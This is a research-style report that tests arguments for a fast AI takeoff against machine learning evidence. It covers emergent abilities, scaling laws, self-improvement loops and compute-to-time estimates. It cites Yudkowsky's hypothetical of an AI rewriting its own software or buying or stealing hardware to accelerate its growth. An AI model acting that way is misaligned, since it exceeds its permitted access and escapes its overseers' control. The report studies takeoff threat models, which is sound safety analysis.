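# Checking the Mechanisms of Fast AI Takeoff Against Machine Learning Evidence

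## What a fast takeoff is and which mechanisms it relies on

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how long that period would last. A *fast takeoff* takes about a year or less. Today, when users find a way around a model's safeguards, its developer can usually fix the flaw in the next version. A takeoff of a few months would leave time for very few such fixes.

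Nobody has seen a takeoff, so the case for a fast one rests on smaller mechanisms that could make AI ability rise quickly. Five come up repeatedly: skills that appear abruptly in larger models, generalisation that begins long after a network has memorised its training data, learning from a prompt alone, computing power already available when a better method is found, and AI systems that help improve AI systems. Researchers can look for each of these in existing systems.

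### Speed, discontinuity and feedback

Arguments about takeoff often conflate how fast progress is, whether it departs suddenly from its earlier trend, and whether AI itself drives it.

Researchers have defined takeoff speed in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A limit of about a year therefore covers all of Bostrom's fast range and part of the moderate one. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. AI Impacts' *Precedents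 for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to estimates of past world output. It found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some interval before it had doubled over one four times as long, both before 3000 BC, when records are sparse. The test's weakness for this report is that a laboratory could build a far superhuman system before output statistics changed at all.

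A discontinuity is a jump off the trend in either ability or its rate of growth. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls progress continuous if an observer could have extrapolated each step from the previous ones. Most technologies progress this way because they combine many small inventions and work tolerably without some of them. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives the example of guns, which began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Its main counterexample is nuclear weapons. A fission chain reaction occurs only once every part is in place, so even an enormous research effort yielded no working weapon until it produced a bomb.

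Progress can be continuous and still fast. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The ten doublings after the first would take less than a year in total and raise the measure about a thousandfold, without any jump in the curve. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to its neighbours. In Davidson's model, about three years pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) reports a wide range for the first interval, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.8 and 12.5 years.

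Feedback means that the output of a process becomes one of its inputs, but the effect can be negligible. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about takeoff, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a self-improvement loop, but it would take a very long time to produce a significant speedup.

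Feedback also doesn't imply a jump. AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot, in which case the acceleration builds gradually. As *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues, a jump requires a threshold, where systems just below it make a few improvements and then stall but systems just above it keep improving. Evidence of feedback isn't enough to show that such a threshold exists.

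### From Good's argument to AI 2027

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and would design better ones. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". His argument relies on one mechanism, the self-improvement loop, but does not specify how fast the loop would run. It also does not rule out the possibility that each successor improves on the last by less, so that the series converges on a machine not much cleverer than the first.

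Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made that gap the central question. What are the returns when an AI system puts its gains in ability back into gaining more ability? To show what is at stake, Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1 a reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Three positions on AI follow:

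- **k below 1.** Returns are logarithmic, so an investment of *w* units of work yields log(*w*), and reinvesting the yield gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first pass yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third is the same to three decimals. Self-improvement fizzles.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI systems join an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually.
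- **k far above 1.** One system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky defended the last position partly with evidence from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns. People have also built on their discoveries for millennia without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, which an AI system could do. But evolution and AI research are very different search processes, and Yudkowsky said that nobody understood the space of cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate *k*.

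The pace of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much it returns. In the first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's fast scenario has short cycles because the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The hardware route adds a second mechanism, *compute overhang*, which is computing power already available that a new method or model could use immediately. In 2008 Yudkowsky also pointed to the gap between chimpanzees and humans as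 a slight hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold. In current terms, that is close to a claim about *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones, and which could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores.

Bostrom put the problem into an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Bostrom's equation is *dI/dt = O/R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) and *R* is recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). While people supply all the effort at a steady rate and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. If *O* then grows in proportion to *I* and *R* stays constant, growth becomes exponential. If *R* falls as well, each doubling takes less time than the last.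 But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear again. The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how *O* and *R* behave, and neither has an agreed unit.

Bostrom expected *O* to rise and *R* to hold steady or fall, partly because of the self-improvement loop and partly because of overhang in hardware and "content". A project could buy more hardware, and a system able to read well might quickly absorb the whole internet. Bostrom also allowed that ability might jump if a single missing insight arrived when everything else was ready. *Superintelligence 6* sets out the argument in ten steps and raises the most doubt about the stage before crossover, because a project's quick improvement may not mean that its progress will become explosive or that its crossover is near. Commenters on the post added that developers would probably have used up cheap hardware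 and existing text on the way to human-level AI. That happened for text, at least, since today's models learned from much of the internet before they reached anything like human ability.

Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research in a feedback loop, but he rejected the idea of a sudden jump. He argued that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and usually arrives earlier, so weaker AI should already have transformed the economy and sped up research by the time a far superhuman system exists. On this view the loop starts weak and strengthens, with no threshold and no large overhang left at the end. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the two men's later debate, still puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Both men also expected very rapid progress once AI could do everything that human researchers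 do, so their disagreement was narrower than it looks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes in detail a fast takeoff inside a fictional company. The takeoff again relies mainly on the self-improvement loop, this time in software alone. The supporting *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts about a year between an AI that outperforms the best human coders and superintelligence, assuming no growth in training compute. Overhang plays a smaller role, because the company can run very many fast copies of a model on computers it already owns.

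### Terms from machine learning

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before large language models existed. Checking their mechanisms against experiments takes some vocabulary that their arguments didn't need.

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters* or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters step by step, and *training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Researchers commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. AI 2027 lists the same figure, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 67 times as much.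 *Effective compute* also accounts for better algorithms, so ten times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient is thirty times the effective compute.

Most of that arithmetic has traditionally gone into *pretraining*, in which the model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token. *Loss* measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is its average loss per token on text it has not seen.

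*Scaling laws* are the regular curves along which loss falls as models, data and compute grow. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that, for language models, loss follows a power law in training compute:

L = a · C^(−α), with α about 0.05

Ten times the compute then lowers loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because part of any text is unpredictable however good the model is. The curves are steady enough for developers to forecast a large model's loss by fitting a line to results from small ones. But the curves don't show the loss at which a model becomes able to debug a large program, so a model's abilities could change suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly.

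After pretraining, developers apply *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the version behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, in which the grader automatically checks whether the answer is right. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, issues a command such as running a piece of code, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hours and sometimes alongside many other agents.

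### The five mechanisms

Two of the mechanisms in the table, in-context learning and grokking, have no direct precursor in the older literature. Researchers named them only in the 2020s, after finding both in trained networks. The closest earlier idea to in-context learning is Bostrom's fast reader.

| Mechanism | Plain claim | Role in a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent abilities | An ability missing from smaller models appears in larger ones, and the smaller ones' scores did not predict it. | One more round of scaling produces a decisive skill, such as doing original research, with no warning. |
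| Grokking | A network that has long since memorised its training data abruptly starts to generalise. | Ability jumps during ordinary training, without new data or a larger model. |
| In-context learning | A model gets better at a task from material in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. | A system already in use masters new fields as fast as it can read, with no wait for retraining. |
| Compute overhang | Computing power already exists that a new method or model could use at once. | One capable system becomes a million copies, or a much larger system, before anyone builds new data centres. |
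| Self-improvement loop | An AI system's output makes that system, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. | Progress accelerates and keeps accelerating after the other gains run out. |

Complete scenarios combine these mechanisms. An emergent skill at research might start the loop, and an overhang might supply the computers for its first cycles. However, an overhang can be used only once and an emergent skill is a single step, so neither can raise ability from human level to far beyond it unless the step is enormous. All five works above therefore rely on the loop.

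### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For most of its history, this argument concerned machines that did not exist, but AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Part of the loop that Good imagined is therefore in daily use, but researchers disagree about whether it has begun to change the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because AI helped with the research. Salvaggio, who reports the estimate, objects that it relies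 on benchmarks with automatically checkable answers, which are the kind of task that reinforcement learning now trains models to do well, and that such gains may not extend to the other skills a self-sustaining loop would require.

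## How to audit a mechanism: state the claim, grade the evidence, convert it to time

METR's estimate and Salvaggio's objection could both be right, because the estimate concerns progress on benchmarks and the objection concerns skills the benchmarks don't cover. To distinguish such claims, an auditor restates the scenario as a measurable claim, finds the closest experiment, grades it, lists how the experiment differs from the claim, and says which results would change the grade. For most scenarios, the auditor must also convert the experiment's results to time, because experiments usually measure computation or model size, while takeoff speed is measured in months.

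### Restating the claim

Scenarios often contain claims like "once AI can do AI research, progress will explode", which are too vague for any experiment to support or refute. A measurable version specifies what rises, by how much, from what input, how fast and how broadly. One example is that if AI systems do all the research at one company while its training compute stays fixed, the company's software efficiency will rise a thousandfold within a year, and its models will improve at tasks well beyond mathematics and coding. A tenfold rise in software efficiency means that reaching a given level of ability takes a tenth of the training compute.

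Those numbers are only illustrative, but they make the claim testable. An essay in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, collects estimates of how fast software efficiency is rising. Several are near threefold a year, and the essay's best guess is tenfold. At those rates, a thousandfold rise takes between three and six years, so the claim requires research to run roughly three to six times as fast as today.

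It also matters whether the claim is about efficiency or the best available ability. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, can greatly improve efficiency without improving the best available ability. The essay's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, so the method offered no way to surpass BERT's abilities.

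### Finding the closest experiment and grading it

The closest experiment is the one that shares the most features with the claim, and it often isn't the best controlled. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models on different combinations of published designs and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment is well controlled, but its largest training runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, and it did not test AI researchers. METR's estimate is closer to the thousandfold claim because it concerns leading models and research with AI help, although nobody can rerun the year without that help for comparison.

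The grade then records how realistic the demonstration is:

- **Argument only.** There is reasoning but no experiment. Good's argument of 1965 belongs here. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, it also assumes without saying so that a machine can repeat the step of designing a better machine.
- **Toy demonstration.** The mechanism appears in a small system that researchers built to study it. Patel and Han's result is a toy demonstration that better data can replace compute.
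- **Narrow demonstration in a full-size system.** A large system shows the mechanism on one kind of task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, so this is a small piece of a self-improvement loop.
- **Frontier demonstration in leading general models.** Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's evidence that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast.
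- **Demonstration at the size and speed the scenario needs.** No self-improvement result has reached this grade, but one common input to scenarios has. If a scenario needs training compute to grow fivefold in a year, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that frontier language models have averaged that rate since 2020.

A high grade for a mechanism does not apply to every claim about it. The twofold speed-up is a frontier demonstration that AI can accelerate research, but the thousandfold claim depends on a larger speed-up under harder conditions.

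### What separates the experiment from the claim

The gap can lie in scale, breadth, calendar speed or feedback.

Small experiments can understate or overstate the gain at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Epoch AI essay reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000, so the small experiments would greatly understate the gain. But the experiments did not reach the last five orders of magnitude of that range. Patel and Han expect their own experiments to overstate the gain, because a large model has capacity to spare and may benefit less from carefully filtered data.

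When most benchmarks show an acceleration, it is easy to overlook whether it extends to other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. It found one in three of its four measures. It found no change in the fourth, which used WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of that kind.

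Feedback requires the gains from one cycle to make the next cycle more productive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that neither a growing AI share of the research nor an improvement to a single component establishes this. For the thousandfold claim, people were still directing the research that METR studied, and the claim also requires training compute to stay fixed.

The last step is to say in advance what would change the grade. Davidson's post is a good model because it splits the loop into three links and reassesses each one. Davidson became much more confident in the first link, that more capable models supply more research labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, that more labour produces more total research effort even if computing power for experiments is scarce, because a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest bottlenecks but not ones that appear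 later. The evidence for the third, that more effort produces more capable models, improved somewhat. The grade of the thousandfold claim would therefore rise if the speed-up kept growing through a year of flat training compute, and fall if the speed-up disappeared when compute stopped growing.

### Converting compute to time

Suppose that a model's success rate at some skill goes from 10 to 90 per cent as effective compute grows by a factor *k*. (This *k* is a ratio of compute and has nothing to do with Yudkowsky's multiplication factor.) If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it is *g*ᵗ times as large after *t* years. The passage ends when *g*ᵗ = *k*, which gives

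t = ln k / ln g

Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, training compute for the largest runs grew about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplying these gives *g* = 12. With *k* = 10, *t* is 2.30 / 2.48, or 0.93 years, about 11 months.

If progress ran ten times faster, the passage would take about five weeks. That means multiplying ln *g* by ten, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 12¹⁰, or about 60 billion, if the pace lasted a year. This is a much stronger assumption than multiplying *g* itself by ten, to 120, which would only shorten the passage to about six months.

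A *k* of 10 also describes a very steep skill. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects, and found that ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate). Raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent adds 4.39 to the log-odds, which requires about 5.6 tenfold increases in compute, so *k* is about 365,000. With *g* = 12, that rise takes five years. A single skill can be far steeper than an average over many subjects, so an audit should not apply one skill's *k* to general ability.

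One check that does not involve compute uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and about 35 more points to do the same on WeirdML. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that rate, the ARC-AGI gain takes about 11 months and the WeirdML gain about two and a half years.

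### Current growth rates

Estimates of growth in training compute agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses fivefold.

Estimates of software efficiency vary much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year (95 per cent interval roughly 1.8 to 6.4). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found about sixfold a year, but its estimates for different model families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. The tenfold guess in the Epoch AI essay has an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, partly because it is meant to include gains from post-training,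 for which there is little public data.

| Training compute per year | Software efficiency per year | g | Time if k = 10 | Time if k = 365,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 11 months | 5.2 years |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 10 months | 4.7 years |
| 5× | 6× | 30 | 8 months | 3.8 years |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5× (growth in chip sales) | 3× | 7.5 | 14 months | 6.4 years |
| 1× (no growth) | 3× | 3 | 25 months | 11.7 years |

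The length of the passage depends on the logarithm of *g*, so raising *g* from 12 to 50 shortens it by only about a third. The steepness of the skill matters far more. The last row applies to software-only scenarios, such as the *Takeoff Forecast* behind AI 2027, and even that row may understate the time. If the largest software gains appear only in larger training runs, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggests, software efficiency would rise more slowly once compute stopped growing.

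Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been buying computing power faster than the world's supply grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI points out that the companies' growth will depend more closely on chip production once they hold a large share of the world's supply.

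A yearly average can also hide large changes of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and reasoning. A *g* based only on pretraining would have left out most of that improvement.

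### How releases turn a curve into steps

The public sees a model's abilities only when a company releases it. In the first row of the table, *k* = 10. If log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, a company releases a model every three months, and the first one succeeds 10 per cent of the time, then the next four succeed 27, 54, 80 and 93 per cent of the time. The underlying curve is smooth, but users see the success rate double overnight from 27 to 54 per cent. If progress were ten times faster, the whole rise would fit between two releases, and one model would fail at almost everything its successor could do.

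Actual releases show steps of this kind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162 and the later GPT-6 Astra 166. That four-point gain equals about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, it would raise a model's score from 50 to about 70 per cent.

Research can also accumulate before a release. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, loss could fall suddenly without any acceleration in research. gw acknowledges that this explanation is speculative, but it fits the same data. Testing internal versions of a model at regular intervals during development would distinguish the two explanations better than testing public releases can. Even frequent measurements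 can mislead, though. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for finding breaks in a trend still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time.

### Common errors

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers and found that "self-improvement" covers several different processes, from a system that refines its own output within fixed limits to open-ended research loops. So a chatbot's ability to correct its own essay is very weak evidence that it can design a better chatbot.

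Another error is to assume that an abrupt curve shows an abrupt event without checking the horizontal axis. Emergent abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, so their timing depends on how quickly developers build larger models. Grokking appears abruptly over training steps, which can convert to a very short time. A change that took 1 per cent of a nine-month training run would last less than three days. But a toy network that makes the same change in a few minutes gives no reason to expect a large model to make it at all.

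The absence of a precedent also doesn't prove that something can't happen. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the existing trend would have underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive. An absence counts for less when no one has had the chance to observe the thing. No company has yet handed all its research to AI systems, so the lack of a runaway loop so far is weak evidence against one.

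The opposite mistake is to treat any precedent for a speed-up as proof that one of the required size is possible. A twofold speed-up would shorten the 11-month passage to between five and six months. Shortening it to five weeks would take a speed-up of about tenfold, and compute for experiments could become the limit before research sped up that much.

### Whether analogy counts as evidence

Many arguments about takeoff rely on analogies with evolution, nuclear reactions or economic growth. One reason to count these analogies as evidence is that nobody has observed a takeoff, so most of what people know about rapid transitions comes from other cases. Some analogies also hold when checked against data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score at classifying images halves about every 9 months. This is close to the 8.4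 months for language models, so predicting the language figure from the image figure would have given a roughly correct answer.

The main objection to analogies is that people can choose the one that suits them. A chain reaction suggests a sudden takeoff and the slow improvement of firearms suggests a gradual one, but neither supplies a value for *k* or *g*. Philosophers also disagree about the underlying argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists David Chalmers among the defenders of an intelligence explosion and David Thorstad among critics who think such arguments often assume rapidly accelerating growth without enough support.

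The image and language estimates are useful together because researchers measured the same quantity in both fields. Nobody has measured a quantity shared by evolution and AI research. An analogy without a shared measurement can help us choose which experiment to run and can reasonably affect how surprised we would be by the result, but a claim that rests on the analogy alone is still graded "argument only".

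## Emergent abilities: do skills appear suddenly with scale?

Emergent abilities would give the least warning of the five mechanisms. The claim is that a developer could train a model slightly larger than its last one and find that it had gained a dangerous general skill, such as doing original AI research, that smaller models had shown no sign of. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly during scaling, as *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts.

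For that to happen, the skill would have to appear over a small increase in scale, be missed by every forecast based on smaller models, and be broad enough to matter outside one kind of test. Evidence for one of these properties isn't evidence for the others. For example, water boils suddenly but at a predictable temperature, and a skill that nobody predicted can be useful only for adding three-digit numbers.

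### The original curves

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the definition given earlier. It collects results from several families of models and plots each test score against training compute. Typically, the score stays at chance level across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises sharply.

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and models in Google's LaMDA family did so until it reached 10²³. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some techniques also began to help only at larger scales. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering, beat asking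 for the answer directly only from about 10²³ FLOP.

These curves contain few points. The GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters differ about 13-fold in training compute, so a rise between them could be sudden or gradual. The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tests from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design differences explain this. In a takeoff scenario, better methods could therefore move a model past a threshold without any increase in its size.

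### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all *L* tokens are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is

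accuracy = pᴸ

For a ten-token answer, steady improvement on each token gives the following scores:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The first row also shows that a small test can miss an ability. A model that gets half the tokens right would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a reader would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

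Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics: exact match, which requires a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the right option is the model's first choice. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

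Token errors aren't really independent, as they acknowledge, but the formula matched the shape of the measured curves. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was falling in models whose scores were still near chance. But they argued that this didn't explain when the scores would start to rise, and that many of the other jumps were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong.

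### Tasks that really are all or nothing

The mirage argument is about measurement and is less reassuring about consequences. A program with one serious bug may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues, in discussing policy, that the outcome people care about is often discontinuous, so a smoother metric may describe the model better without describing its effects.

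The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on a fraction *e* of its steps, it finishes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives

n ≈ 0.69 / e

An agent with an error rate of 1 per cent per step can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 0.5 per cent, the figure is about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time. Measured in human working time, this length is called the model's time horizon. On a task of fixed length, the same steady progress looks abrupt. At an error rate of 1 per cent, an agent completes a 500-step task 0.7 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate once raises this to 8 per cent, halving it twice to 29 per cent, and halving it three times to 54 per cent.

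So a smooth cause can have an abrupt practical effect, but anyone who measured the error rate could have predicted it. However, the calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. An agent that learned to correct nine in ten of its mistakes would finish tasks about ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show no change. Better error correction could therefore plausibly cause an unexpected jump in the length of tasks that agents can finish. Only tests that give the agent enough time to make mistakes and recover from them would detect the improvement.

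### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They found that models with the same pretraining loss had about the same test scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

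They repeated the MMLU and C-Eval measurements with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability that a model gave to the correct option was flat while the loss was above 2.2 and rose once the loss fell below that. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, improved before the threshold but was still no better than 0.75, the score for assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the four options. A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting any better at identifying the right ones. The result counts against part of the mirage argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared. It doesn't affect their results on arithmetic.

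Below the threshold, scores rose gradually, which is less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests. The jump on MMLU may also have a mundane cause. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to models learning how to answer in multiple-choice format. That would be a real change inside the model, but not a sudden gain in knowledge of subjects like law or chemistry. Du and colleagues caution that larger models may not have any further thresholds.

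Zhao and colleagues offered an explanation that neither side of the dispute had considered, which is that random variation between training runs can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from luck. This team trained small Transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points, or seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As size increased, the proportion of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two clusters also appeared with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause them.

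They found similar clusters in a real language model. They erased the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, and retrained 80 copies on text that was 10 per cent MMLU questions. Some copies relearned how to answer the questions and others stayed near zero. Copies of a model three times as large consistently relearned how to answer them.

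Suppose a skill has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a model of one size and an 80 per cent chance in a model of the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64 per cent chance of finding the skill only in the larger one. That result would look like a clean threshold, even though a fifth of models trained at the smaller size would have the skill. Training many small models would reveal this variation, but nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times.

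Skills can also appear abruptly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained with different random seeds. On a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the small models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring saved copies, which are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

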